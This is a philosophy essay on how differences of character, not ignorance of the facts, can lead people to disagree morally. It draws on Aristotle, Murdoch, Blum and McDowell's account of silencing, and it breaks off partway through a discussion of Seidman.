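# Moral disagreement without ignorance: how differences of character lead people to see and weigh moral conflicts differently

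## What can two people disagree about when they agree on the facts?

People disagree morally when they hold opposed convictions about what is right or wrong, or about what matters and how much. Many such disagreements arise because one side lacks some information or has reasoned badly from it. But sometimes people disagree even though they seem to have the same information and to think about it with equal care. One explanation, which goes back to Aristotle's ethics, is that people of different character see different things in the same situation, or give the same things different importance.

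Suppose an employer asks a manager for a reference for a former colleague who is also the manager's friend. The colleague once missed a safety check while his parent was dying, but nobody was harmed. Anna, Ben and Carla each say what they would do in the manager's place. Anna would mention the missed check, and she sees a clear duty to do so and nothing that conflicts with it. Ben would also mention it, but with regret, because he sees a conflict between honesty and loyalty. Carla sees the same conflict as Ben but would leave the missed check out.

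The example works only if all three know the same facts. If Ben believed that the new job involved heavy machinery while Carla believed that it was clerical, they might share a principle (warn people of serious dangers) and differ only over whether there was a danger. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, describes such cases, in which two people expect different consequences from an action and so may not disagree morally at all. One of them is in *non-moral ignorance*, which means not knowing facts that can be stated without moral terms. Smyth reports that virtually every prominent moral realist who has written on the problem appeals to non-moral ignorance to explain why people disagree. To rule out that explanation here, Anna, Ben and Carla must also agree about what the new job involves, how likely the man is to miss another check, and what a frank letter would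 do to his chances.

Familiar examples from the literature rarely separate moral disagreement from disagreement about the facts. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student in wartime France who was torn between staying with his mother, who had no other consolation, and leaving to fight the Germans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* notes that some readers trace their uncertainty about the student to uncertainty about consequences. They think he should go if he could really help to defeat the Germans, and stay if he would make little difference. Others think the two obligations are equally weighty whatever the consequences. Two people who disagree about what the student should do may therefore be disagreeing about how much he could contribute to the war.

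### Four points of divergence

Even when the three managers agree on the facts, they can differ in four ways: what they notice, whether they see a conflict, how they weigh it, and what they decide.

A person can know a fact without noticing that it bears on what she should do. Anna knows that the man is her friend, but the friendship may not strike her as relevant to the letter. *Salience* is the degree to which a feature stands out to a person as relevant to what to do. *Moral perception* is taking in which features of a particular situation matter morally, before or without explicit reasoning. Lawrence Blum, in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), counts the difference between people who see such features and people who miss them among the most important moral differences. He argues that someone may deliberate well and hold excellent principles but get no use out of either if she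 does not perceive the situation as a moral one.

Blum's best-known example, which Vance and Werner (2022) quote at length in *Attentional Moral Perception*, is set in a subway carriage. John and Joan are sitting, and a woman with two rather full shopping bags is standing. John is aware of her but pays her little attention, whereas Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. The case illustrates a difference in salience, but John and Joan don't quite agree on the facts, because the woman's discomfort is a non-moral fact that John may not have registered. If Joan told him, he might get up at once. The case of the reference is a better test because Anna already knows that the man is her friend and that his parent was dying.

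Vance and Werner also distinguish two meanings of "moral perception". In the first, a person's experience represents moral properties themselves, so that the person literally sees wrongness as one sees colour. In the second, more modest meaning, which they defend, a person's attention tends to go to morally relevant features, such as a wince of pain, and this pattern of attention then affects what the person judges. The definition above is compatible with both.

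A *consideration* is any feature of a situation that counts morally for or against doing something, and a *moral conflict* is a situation in which considerations favour incompatible actions. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is no longer in his right mind. The duty to repay a debt favours returning it and the duty to protect people from harm favours keeping it, so there is a conflict. Not every moral conflict is a moral dilemma, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, in discussing this case, that a genuine dilemma requires that neither side override the other, whereas Socrates holds that protecting people takes priority. Ben and Carla likewise each think that one consideration prevails and that the other still counts. Neither believes that the manager will do wrong whatever she writes.

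Anna could have come to deny that there is a conflict in two ways. The friendship may never have stood out to her. Or it may have stood out vividly, perhaps even kept her awake, and she concluded that friendship is no reason to keep a safety matter from an employer. The example fits both versions of Anna. The first differs from Ben in what she notices, and the second only in what she takes to count. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighing a consideration, which still leaves it counting for something, from cancelling it, which leaves it counting for nothing in the case at hand. Ben holds that honesty outweighs loyalty, while the Anna who lay awake holds that the safety matter cancels loyalty.

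Ben's regret fits his view of the case. According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Moral Dilemmas*, a moral requirement outweighed by a stronger one can keep some force and still justify remorse, an apology or compensation. Ben might reasonably call his friend to apologize before he posts the letter. But regret doesn't prove that someone sees a conflict. Anna can be sorry that a man with a dying parent will now have a harder time finding work, even if she doesn't think she had any reason to spare him.

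The *weight* of a consideration is how much it counts against others in a given case. Ben and Carla have the same two considerations in view and weigh them differently. This difference does not by itself show that Carla is less honest than Ben. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong reason against making it, and gives due but not overriding weight to the fact that a statement would be true as a reason for making it. Carla proposes to leave a truth unsaid. She does not propose to write that the man never missed a check, and no one has asked her whether he did. A person who values honesty a good deal can do that, although a direct question from the employer would change her position considerably.

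The verdict comes last, and it hides much of what came before it.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stands out | The missed check; the friendship may or may not | The missed check and the friendship | The missed check and the friendship |
| Is there a conflict? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What weighs more? | Nothing to weigh | Honesty | Loyalty |
| Verdict | Mention it | Mention it, with regret | Leave it out |

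Anna and Ben reach the same verdict but disagree about whether there was a conflict. Carla agrees with Ben that there was one, but they disagree about its weight. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would group Ben with Anna, though he understands the situation more as Carla does. Likewise, a manager who thought only of the friendship, and never felt that the missed check mattered, would leave it out just as Carla does, yet Carla might be appalled by her.

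One might object that the example of the three managers assumes a clear line between the facts and their moral significance. Iris Murdoch doubted that there is one. Bergqvist (2018), in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, follows her in holding that a person's outlook is an unruly mix of evaluative and non-evaluative claims, and that people's moral differences do not sort neatly into the two kinds. Anna might call what happened negligence where Carla calls it a bad week, and neither description is purely factual. The example still works if some descriptions are both factual and moral, because it needs only a list of facts that all three managers would accept, such as the date of the check, the state of the parent's health and the absence of injury. Murdoch's point matters more in ordinary life, where an outlook also affects which facts people believe and which they bother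 to find out, so a disagreement that begins in character will often include a factual one.

### What character is, and what it is not

*Character* here means a person's lasting dispositions to notice, feel, value and choose. It includes vices as well as virtues, and it is broader than a score on a personality questionnaire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes a virtue as a disposition that goes "all the way down", unlike a habit such as drinking tea. An honest person's honesty shows in what she chooses, whom she befriends, how she brings up her children and which stories of trickery she doesn't find funny. People have virtues to different degrees, and most fairly virtuous people have blind spots. For example, someone who is notably kind in demanding situations may be less than kind to strangers whose accents she looks down on.

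A passing mood can cause the same kind of disagreement. If Carla would have mentioned the check on Monday but left it out on Friday because a funeral had softened her, her character does not explain why she and Ben differ. A difference of character must last longer than a mood, but it need not be lifelong. In *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, an outline of a paper in progress, Nguyen and Bailey (2025) discuss contrasting moral temperaments, such as those of the empathetic person and the angry "moral warrior", for whom reasons of empathy have low salience. They allow that such a temperament may change slowly over a life, provided it is stable over any long part of that life.

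Culture is harder to separate from character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) recounts work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They pointed to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults, and traced it to settlers from herding economies, where a reputation for violent retaliation deterred cattle theft. This explains a difference between populations, but not why two brothers from the same Southern town might respond to the same insult in opposite ways. There it is natural to suspect a difference of character. Culture and character are not always rival explanations, since the culture people grow up in helps form their characters. For the example, it is enough to suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla grew up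 in the same place and learned much the same things about friendship and work.

Self-interest would also spoil the example. Anna might fear legal trouble if the man later caused an accident, or Carla might want a favour from him. Such stakes can lead people to resist a moral view because it is inconvenient. The Stanford entry on disagreement lists them among the distorting factors that philosophers use to explain disagreement away, along with bias, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. We can imagine a stake removed and ask whether the judgement would stay the same, for example whether Carla would still leave the check out if she were never going to see the man again. A settled readiness to let one's own advantage count is harder to remove, because it is a vice, and so part of character as defined here, and it will cause disagreements of its own.

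A person's role should also be distinguished from her character. Nguyen and Bailey observe that professional codes differ, requiring engineers to report violations and lawyers to keep confidences, and that a spontaneous person can learn to follow rules in a professional role. If Anna mentions the check only because her firm requires managers to, she and Carla may have very similar characters but respond differently because their employers have different rules.

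### A weak thesis and a strong thesis

The idea that character explains moral disagreement can mean two things. The weak thesis is that differences of character cause some moral disagreement. The strong thesis is that some of that disagreement involves no ignorance or error, whether about the facts, in the reasoning, or about morality itself.

The weak thesis is a causal claim, so it needs evidence about causes. The example provides none, because it stipulates that the three differ in character. Smyth remarks that a philosopher who blames a disagreement on one party's irrationality, but turns out to mean by rationality mainly having the right beliefs, has only described the disagreement again. Explanations based on character can make the same mistake. If the only sign that Carla is especially loyal is that she left out the missed check, her loyalty does not explain the omission. The evidence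 has to come from elsewhere in her life, such as how she treats other friends or what she tends to notice about people in trouble. A good deal of evidence is needed, since even a series of similar actions is a poor basis for attributing a trait to someone whose reasons we do not know.

The weak thesis does not imply that both parties see the matter as they should. In *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, Katsafanas (2024) imagines two women's reactions to a joke that relies on racial stereotypes. Beatrice experiences the joke as repulsively offensive, and Clarice experiences it as charming. Katsafanas expects most readers to think Beatrice's view is better. If lasting differences between the two women explain their reactions, the weak thesis is true of them, but Clarice may still be missing something she ought to see.

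The strong thesis therefore needs an argument about correctness, which psychological data alone cannot provide. Ruling out non-moral ignorance is not enough, because Carla could know every fact on the list and still make an error in weighing them by failing to appreciate how much the safety of the man's future colleagues matters. More information about the job would not correct that error.

The strong thesis also doesn't follow from the claim that a community benefits from having both people like Ben and people like Carla. Nguyen and Bailey explore that claim through cases similar to that of the reference, such as teachers who disagree about whether to punish a student plagiarist or give the student a second chance, and a loyal friend compared with a critical, honest one. They warn that they have no conclusive argument for the claim. Even if they had one, the strong thesis would need a further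 step, because a court may do better for hearing two committed advocates even if one of them is wrong.

A disagreement is *radical* if it would persist in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope to reach. The definition is limited to reachable conditions because, as Smyth argues, nobody can know what a perfectly informed and impartial observer would believe. Philosophers dispute which influences count as shortcomings that better conditions would remove, with emotion a contested case. They also dispute what radical disagreement would imply for moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks.

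Radical disagreement can still involve error. Ben and Carla might still disagree under the best conditions available to human beings, even if one of them was mistaken in a way that no such conditions would expose. Evidence that their disagreement would persist would count against many of the usual explanations based on ignorance and bias, but it would not show that both had weighed honesty and loyalty correctly.

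## How could character affect what a person notices?

If differences of character cause some moral disagreements, a lasting disposition must affect what a person notices on a particular occasion. In Book III, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether people wish for what is good or for what appears good to them. The first answer implies that someone who chooses badly did not wish for what he chose, and the second that whether something is worth wishing for depends only on how it appears to each person. Aristotle replies that each person wishes for what appears good to him, but that the good person judges each kind of thing rightly and things appear to him as they are. He compares the good person to someone in good health, to whom food tastes as it should, while the same food may taste bitter to the sick. He thinks most people go wrong because pleasure appears good to them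 even when it isn't.

In the next chapter Aristotle considers the excuse that everyone pursues what appears good but nobody controls how things appear, because the end appears to each person according to his character. He does not dispute the role of character, but replies that people are partly responsible for their characters, and so partly responsible for how the end appears to them. In the twelfth chapter of Book VI he says that vice perverts people and leads them to err about the starting points of action, which are the ends they deliberate from. A greedy executor dividing an estate may start from the thought that more for himself is better, and reason flawlessly from there. This leaves open whether his vice is itself a kind of ignorance. Good starting points come largely from upbringing. In Book I Aristotle requires students of ethics to have good habits already, and says that a person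 with a good upbringing has the starting points or can easily get them, without at first needing the reasons behind them.

These passages concern what a person aims at, and explaining what she notices takes a further step. Presumably someone who cares about an end looks out for whatever bears on it. A manager who wants above all to deal fairly with employers will read a request for a reference with the demands of the new job in mind, while one who wants above all to stand by people will think first of the man who needs the job. Aristotle does not state this step in these chapters, although elsewhere in Book VI he says that experience gives older people an eye with which they see correctly.

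Scholars disagree about what it is for an end to *appear* good. In *Aristotle on the Apparent Good*, Jessica Moss argues that things appear good to people much as they appear round or small, and through the same capacity, *phantasia* (usually translated "imagination"), which is also at work in dreams and visualization. An appearance of this kind can survive a contrary belief. Aristotle's example, in *On the Soul*, is the sun, which looks about a foot across even to someone convinced that it is larger than the inhabited earth. Moss's article *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) takes at face value Aristotle's remark that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes right the things toward it. On her reading, virtue of character, which she treats as a trained condition of the non-rational part of the soul, sets the goal, and practical wisdom works out how to reach it.

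On the rival, intellectualist reading, an end appears good to someone when he believes it is good, and practical wisdom helps settle what the end should be. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Jakob Leth Fink's volume on *phantasia* contrasts the two views. Intellectualists can cite a passage in Book VI where Aristotle seems to credit practical wisdom with a true conception of the end, though the Greek is ambiguous and may refer only to what promotes the end.

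The dispute affects what we should expect when people disagree. Suppose that revenge appears good to one man and shabby to another. If appearing good is just a matter of belief, then an argument that changes the first man's belief also changes how revenge appears to him. If Moss is right, the man could accept the argument and revenge could still appear good to him, because changing the appearance takes practice. Two people could then share all their beliefs about revenge and still differ in how it strikes them when someone insults them.

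### Attention, concepts and emotions

Suppose a trainee is presenting some figures to a client, and the head of the team interrupts to correct a mistake in them. The trainee flushes and says little for the rest of the meeting. Two colleagues, Ruth and Simon, are in the room. Ruth thinks the head of the team treated the trainee badly, and Simon sees nothing wrong. Their characters could have led them to disagree by affecting their attention, concepts or emotions.

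Ruth may have been watching the trainee while Simon checked the new figure against his notes. Perhaps she habitually keeps an eye on whoever has the least power in a room. If so, they differ in which facts they registered, or kept in mind long enough to think about. Cooper and Lawson-Frost (2021), in *Iris Murdoch on Moral Vision*, describe people who walk past a homeless person in the street. It never occurs to most of them that there is a decision to make. Cooper and Lawson-Frost also distinguish two ways a boss might be sexist. One boss believes that men are cleverer than women and ignores evidence to the contrary. Another says all the right things about equality but overlooks men's small mistakes and is harsh about women's. The second boss has the facts, but the wrong ones stand out to him, and he may not realise it.

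Lawrence Blum's case of John and Joan on the subway, described earlier, is about attention of this kind. If John regularly fails to notice other people's discomfort, Blum counts this as a defect of character, though not a very serious one. His case of Theresa and Julio is harder to explain by missing information. Julio works in the department Theresa runs, and he has a leg condition that often causes him pain. He asks her to help work out arrangements that would let him do his job. Theresa accepts that the company has a legal duty to accommodate him, but she keeps offering less than he needs and gives him the impression that she thinks he should pull himself together. She knows that he is in pain, but she has not grasped how bad it is or what it means for him.

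Blum uses such cases to separate perceiving from judging. Judging, in his sense, means deciding which principle applies or what one ought to do, and a person can judge a situation only after she has taken it in under some description. Theresa applies the right principle to the right employee, but she has already misunderstood his situation. Blum also doubts that moral perception is a single ability. Someone may be quick to notice physical discomfort and slow to notice a racial slight, so we learn little from hearing that one person is more perceptive than another unless we also hear what she is more perceptive about.

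Now suppose that Ruth and Simon both saw the trainee flush, but Ruth thinks of the correction as humiliating and Simon thinks of it as candid. They differ in which evaluative concepts they have ready. Words such as *cruel*, *tactful* and *disloyal* describe an action and evaluate it at once. Murdoch called them "normative-descriptive words", and philosophers now usually follow Bernard Williams in calling them *thick* concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* describes a disagreement about how they work. R. M. Hare, the leading moral philosopher in Oxford in the 1950s, would have analysed "rude" into a neutral description and an evaluation added by the speaker. Hilary Putnam, who drew on Murdoch, argued that the two parts are too entangled for anyone to separate. On Hare's view, Ruth and Simon see the same thing and add different evaluations. Putnam's view implies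 that someone with no feeling for why humiliation matters will have trouble telling which corrections are humiliating, because no neutral description covers them all.

Simon knows the word "humiliating", but he may not understand the concept deeply. Murdoch thought that people go on learning a concept long after they can use the word. Katsafanas cites her example of courage, which a person may think of as daring or ferocity at twenty, but at forty may find in someone who coolly chooses a labour camp over an easy compromise with a tyrant. Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, gives the example of love. A child learns the word from the nursery rhyme about Mary, whose lamb followed her to school. An adult knows that a former lover who follows Mary about against her wishes is showing obsession rather than love. Someone who has not learned the difference may see him waiting outside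 her office and find it touching.

A person's concepts depend heavily on where she grew up and what she has read, and it would be odd to credit her character with a word that everyone around her uses. But character may still matter, because two people with the same vocabulary can differ in which words come to mind first and in how much experience they have of what those words describe. A person who has often had to apologize for her bluntness is likely to understand tact better than one who has never thought an apology necessary.

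Emotion can also affect what a person notices. Suppose that Simon saw the flush and would agree that the correction was humiliating, but he resents the trainee and enjoys seeing him taken down. He sees the trainee's silence as a sign of a deserved lesson, while Ruth, who pities the trainee, sees it as distress. In *On Dreams*, Aristotle says that a slight resemblance is enough to make a frightened coward think he sees his enemies approaching, and to make a man in love think he sees the person he desires. Katsafanas quotes a more reflective example from Murdoch's novel *The Black Prince*. The narrator, Bradley Pearson, says that he feels pity, annoyance, guilt and disgust when he thinks of his sister, and that he presents her in the "light" of these feelings, diminished by his own perception. He then tries again and describes her as a brave woman who endured her unhappiness with dignity.

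Emotion can hide things as well. In another of Blum's cases, a man named Tim is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. A taxi driver passes them and stops for Tim, who is white. Tim is so relieved that at first he doesn't notice what the driver has done. Anyone might be relieved, so one lapse is little evidence about Tim's character. Strong feeling also doesn't guarantee insight. Cooper and Lawson-Frost point to Othello, who believes he has at last seen that his wife is unfaithful, when in fact his subordinate has deceived him.

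Differences in attention, description and emotion usually occur together, since people look longer at those they pity and find harsher words for those they resent. But Ruth may need to respond to each differently when she tries to change Simon's mind. If he was only looking elsewhere, asking whether he saw the trainee's face may be enough. If he saw it and thought the correction was candid, she will have to persuade him that another word fits better, perhaps by reminding him of a time when someone corrected him in public. If he resents the trainee, he may agree with everything she says and remain unmoved until the resentment fades.

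### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Murdoch's best-known example, from her essay "The Idea of Perfection", involves attention, concepts and emotion. A mother, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, sometimes positively rude and always "tiresomely juvenile". M nevertheless behaves beautifully to her and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died, so that any later change must be in M's mind and not in D's behaviour. M, who is capable of self-criticism, tells herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than juvenile.

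According to Jamieson, M exchanges one set of thick concepts for another without acquiring new information about D. Jamieson says it seems obvious that M has overcome a misunderstanding and that this matters morally, and Murdoch meant the example to embarrass philosophers whose theories prevented them from saying so. Some of them thought that mental activity that doesn't show in conduct is at best a shadow of what people say and do. On their view, M's change of mind could have no moral importance, because she behaved just as well before it as after. Others thought that moral words do not describe anything, so they could not say that M had learned something about D by finding better ones.

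Murdoch's named opponents differed a good deal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hare held that a moral statement prescribes what to do, and that a speaker may choose any prescription he would apply to everyone in similar circumstances. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people must choose their values without even that constraint, and that they feel anguish when they realize it. The stated target of "The Idea of Perfection" is Stuart Hampshire, whose *Thought and Action* (1959) Murdoch regarded as the most explicit defence of the view of the self behind Hare's theory. She rejected the picture they all shared, of a person who faces a world of facts and makes a free choice about it. On that picture, Ruth and Simon face the same facts and choose different principles.

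Murdoch had proposed an alternative in "Vision and Choice in Morality", written for a 1956 symposium with R. W. Hepburn. Anil Gomes, in *Iris Murdoch*, describes her as an ally of Hepburn who thought he had not gone far enough. Hepburn wanted moral philosophers to take seriously the patterns and meanings that people find in their own lives. Murdoch agreed, but objected that he treated this interpretation as a mere preliminary to choosing. She argued that moral differences can be differences of vision and not only of choice, and that sometimes a person needs a fresh vision more than another attempt to specify the facts. In "The Idea of Perfection" she wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can see". She thought that people's vision shows in what they say and leave unsaid, how they assess others and what they find funny, as well as in what they decide.

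Two people may see a situation the same way and still decide differently, as Ben and Carla seem to do over the reference, so not every moral difference need be one of vision. But Murdoch's argument requires only that people sometimes differ in what they see before they make any choice. If Simon never saw anything in the meeting that called for a decision, it would be misleading to say that he chose a different principle from Ruth's.

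A more serious objection is that M simply corrects a mistake. She misjudged D out of jealousy and snobbery, and later judged her correctly. If so, the example gives no reason to think that two people could see D differently without one of them being wrong. Jamieson discusses a related complaint by Stanley Cavell, who thought that M overcomes her snobbery in one case, but that nothing in the story suggests she has come to see herself, or the possibilities of her world, differently.

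Most of this objection seems right. Murdoch does imagine that M's new view is accurate, so M does correct a mistake. But M could have known everything D had ever said and done, and reasoned from it without error, and still have found D juvenile. She made the mistake because she was jealous and snobbish, and corrected it by being honest with herself about that. The objection is therefore compatible with the weak thesis, and even provides an example of it, since M's character caused her mistake. The story becomes one of disagreement if we imagine that M has a sister who isn't jealous and has found D delightful from the start. The two women could have argued about D for years while agreeing on everything she had said and done.

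Some readers of Murdoch go further and deny that M's later view has to be the more accurate one. Katsafanas notes that M is trying to see D "justly and lovingly" as well as accurately, and that impartial observers might well side with the earlier M. He also cites Mark Hopwood, who reads Murdoch as rejecting the idea that all good observers would converge on a single view. Murdoch does say that M's effort is peculiarly her own, down to its details. This gives the strong thesis a little support, but two good portraits of D could look very different and both be true to her, because each might show something the other left out. The strong thesis needs a further argument to show that one observer could be right to call D vulgar and another right to deny it.

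Katsafanas also offers a counterexample to the idea, suggested by Aristotle's comparison with health, that a better character always brings clearer sight. It comes from another of Murdoch's novels, *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine*. Harriet is attentive, loving and unselfish, and she thinks hard about what courage and love require of her. Yet she trusts her husband so completely that she has never suspected his nine-year affair. When she finds out, she is tempted to describe it as a "scrape". An Aristotelian could reply that Harriet lacks practical wisdom and so is not fully good. That may be right, but the reply needs evidence besides her mistake about her husband. Without it, the claim that good people see truly is true only by definition.

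### Is it really perception?

Murdoch, Blum and Aristotle all use the language of sight, but it isn't obvious that they mean sensory perception. Gomes points out that "moral vision" can mean seeing moral things, as "colour vision" means seeing colours, or seeing in a moral way, as "blurry vision" means seeing blurrily. Moral vision in the first sense would mean that Ruth sees the cruelty of the correction, and in the second that she deserves some credit for having looked properly.

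Taken literally, the first sense implies that we perceive moral features along with colours and shapes. Eve Rabinoff's *Perception in Aristotle's Ethics* attributes a view of this kind to Aristotle, arguing that intellect informs human perception, so that people perceive particular things as good or bad and as occasions to act. Gomes thinks that the literal reading does not suit Murdoch, who repeatedly said that she was using a metaphor. It fits her better to say that a person is sensitive to what a situation requires, whether or not she literally sees it. John McDowell later built his account of virtue on such a sensitivity. Gomes doubts that even this is quite what Murdoch meant. Murdoch believed that the same selfish fantasies can keep someone from seeing either a blade of grass or another person, and the words that M finds for D are ordinary ones such as "spontaneous". In his view, Murdoch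 has no separate category of moral vision and is describing the difficult task of finding the right concepts for individual people and things.

Psychologists have looked for an effect on perception itself. Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel reported in 2014 that people who saw words flashed briefly on a screen recognized moral words more often than other words, which they called a "moral pop-out effect". Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl replied that they could produce the same effect with clothing-related words. They suggested that the moral words were easier to recognize because they were related to each other, so reading one prepared people for the next. Even if the original interpretation were correct, recognizing the word "kill" on a screen is very different from recognizing that a colleague has humiliated somebody.

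Another test is whether a moral appearance persists when a person believes otherwise, as the sun still looks small to people who know it is huge. Some moral appearances seem to persist in this way. A man who grew up in a strict household may still find it shocking when a child contradicts her father, years after concluding that there is nothing wrong with it. But a persistent feeling would explain his reaction as well as a persistent perception would, and it is hard to think of an ordinary case that would show which it is.

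Suppose there is no moral perception in the literal sense, and Ruth's senses give her no information that Simon's do not give him. The difference between them might still lie in attention, as Vance and Werner hold, or in quick judgements that they make without noticing. If it lies in attention, much of the thesis still holds. People of different character would still start deliberating with different considerations in mind, and careful reasoning would not make up for what never came to mind. We could still praise or blame people for what they habitually overlook. But Ruth could not justify her view by saying that she saw the cruelty, in the way that she could justify a claim about the colour of the trainee's tie. She would have to point to the flush and the silence and explain why they matter.

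If Ruth and Simon differ in their quick judgements, saying that Simon didn't see the cruelty means only that he very quickly judged there wasn't any. That comes closer to describing the disagreement than to explaining it. The concepts he has ready or the resentment he feels might explain why he judged that way, but those explanations don't depend on the language of sight.

Differences in attention alone also don't explain every disagreement. In the version of the case where Anna lay awake over the reference, she was attending to the friendship as closely as Ben was, but she still disagreed with him about whether it counted.

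## Can one person see a moral conflict where another sees none?

The Anna who lay awake over the reference thought about her friendship with the man for hours and still concluded that it gave her no reason to leave out the missed check. On the philosopher John McDowell's account, a person of good character sometimes has nothing to weigh, because she sees reasons on only one side. This differs from saying that Anna found honesty weightier than loyalty, as Ben did, and was just more sure of it. If McDowell is right, Ben could see a conflict where Anna sees none, and Anna could be the one who understands the situation.

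### Virtue as a sensitivity

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts with kindness. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it. Unlike a lioness defending her cubs, she doesn't act from blind instinct. Her reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware that it does. McDowell calls this awareness a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement, and he counts what a person learns through it as knowledge. She doesn't need to think of her action as "kind", only as the thing to do.

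He then argues that the sensitivity is the virtue. Someone who comforts a colleague only to improve her reputation isn't showing kindness. A kind person does it only because the colleague needs comfort, so her awareness of that need fully explains what she does. A virtue is whatever state explains a person's virtuous actions, and the sensitivity already explains them.

McDowell also argues that kindness requires fairness. Suppose an action will upset one person, but another person has a right to it. Someone who responded only to hurt feelings would get this case wrong, and McDowell thinks a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct. A kind person must therefore be able to tell when a right matters more than hurt feelings, which takes fairness. Since any two virtues might bear on the same case, he concludes that all virtues are aspects of a single ability to recognize what situations require.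 He is describing complete virtue, which perhaps few people or none have. His account is doubtful as a description of actual people, who, as Blum pointed out, are often quick to see one kind of thing and slow to see another.

McDowell thinks that even if virtue is knowledge, nobody can write it down. However subtle a code of conduct was, its author would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though she hadn't changed her mind about anything. For example, "Never hide a colleague's lapse from an employer" sounds sensible, but it seems wrong to apply it to one late arrival ten years ago. She could add an exception for trivial lapses, but then she would need judgement to tell which lapses are trivial.

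McDowell argues that a moral judgement need not be arbitrary just because there is no rule behind it. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add two writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fitted both the rule we had in mind and his own. So even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary. McDowell infers that moral judgement can depend on such a sense too. In a hard case, one person may run out of arguments and be able to say only "Don't you see?", and there may still be something to see. She may also manage to describe the case in a way that makes the other person see it, although no description will compel agreement as a proof does.

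The comparison answers a general suspicion about judgements that don't follow from rules, but it gives no assurance about any particular dispute. Ben and Anna might each say "Don't you see?" to the other. McDowell concedes that mathematics differs importantly in having no hard cases of this sort.

Without a code, there is also no fixed ranking of concerns. McDowell imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her knowledge of the trouble explain why she did this, but she had other concerns that she could have acted on. To understand why she acted on this one, we have to understand how she thinks a person should live, which shows in the fact she finds salient. McDowell uses "salient" in an unusually strong sense, in which a salient fact stands out as a reason for acting and also leaves the person with no reason to do anything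 else.

### Silencing and outweighing

McDowell reaches this strong claim by considering *continence*, or self-control, which means acting rightly while overcoming a contrary inclination. Aristotle held that continence is good but falls short of virtue. Suppose a courageous soldier counted the danger as a reason to run away, but stood firm because he had a better reason to stay. McDowell asks why he wouldn't feel some inclination to run, in proportion to the weight he gave the danger. If he did, he would differ from a merely continent soldier only in degree. McDowell thinks they differ in kind, so he concludes that the courageous soldier does not weigh the danger at all. The soldier knows he may die, and he values his life, but the requirement to stay *silences* the danger, meaning that here and now it is no reason to leave.

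A continent soldier also knows that he should stay, and he does stay. According to McDowell, he still doesn't see quite what the courageous soldier sees, because his desire to run clouds his view. McDowell needs this claim to identify virtue with knowledge. If two people could see exactly the same thing and only one acted well without a struggle, virtue would have to include something besides seeing.

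McDowell had already defended silencing in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), his reply to Philippa Foot. As *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) explains, he argued there that moral reasons do not depend on what a person happens to desire. If they did, Anna and Ben might see the same situation and merely want different things. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug, 2022) quotes a passage in which McDowell denies that a virtuous person weighs the requirements of virtue against other reasons at all, even if virtue would always outweigh them.

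Ben does weigh friendship against honesty. If the friendship had been older, or the man had once saved Ben's life, Ben would have had to think again. Anna would not, because as long as honesty requires her to mention the check, friendship, however strong, gives her no reason to leave it out.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. In a note, McDowell says that whether courage requires someone to face a risk depends partly on how grave the risk is and how much the end matters. So Anna may have had to compare the safety matter with the friendship to find out what honesty required, and only then concluded that the friendship gave her no reason against doing it. A critic could say that she weighed the two and then disregarded the weaker consideration. McDowell's defenders can answer that a fact may help settle what someone must do without remaining a reason against doing it. A doctor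 who considers a patient's age when deciding whether to operate doesn't have to think, once she has decided to go ahead, that his age is still a reason not to.

McDowell also limits silencing to cases in which virtue clearly requires something. He allows that weaker moral reasons can be overridden, that some questions about what to do have no single right answer, and that a person may have to make the best of a bad situation. Anne Margaret Baxley, one of his main critics, thinks he means that a requirement silences only non-moral considerations, such as danger or pleasure. If so, his view does not help Anna, because loyalty to a friend is a moral consideration. Haug reads him as saying that a clear requirement silences everything opposed to it, including weaker moral considerations. McDowell's remark that hurt feelings are not the morally important fact when somebody else has a right fits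 Haug's reading better. But even on that reading, Anna would have to show that honesty clearly requires her to mention the check, which Carla denies.

### Having no temptation and seeing no reason

Jeffrey Seidman, in "Two Sides of Silencing" (2005), separates two claims that McDowell treats as one. *Motivational silencing* means a virtuous person feels no temptation to act against virtue. *Rational silencing* means she does not believe she has any reason to. Seidman accepts the claim about temptation but thinks the claim about reasons is true in only a small class of cases.

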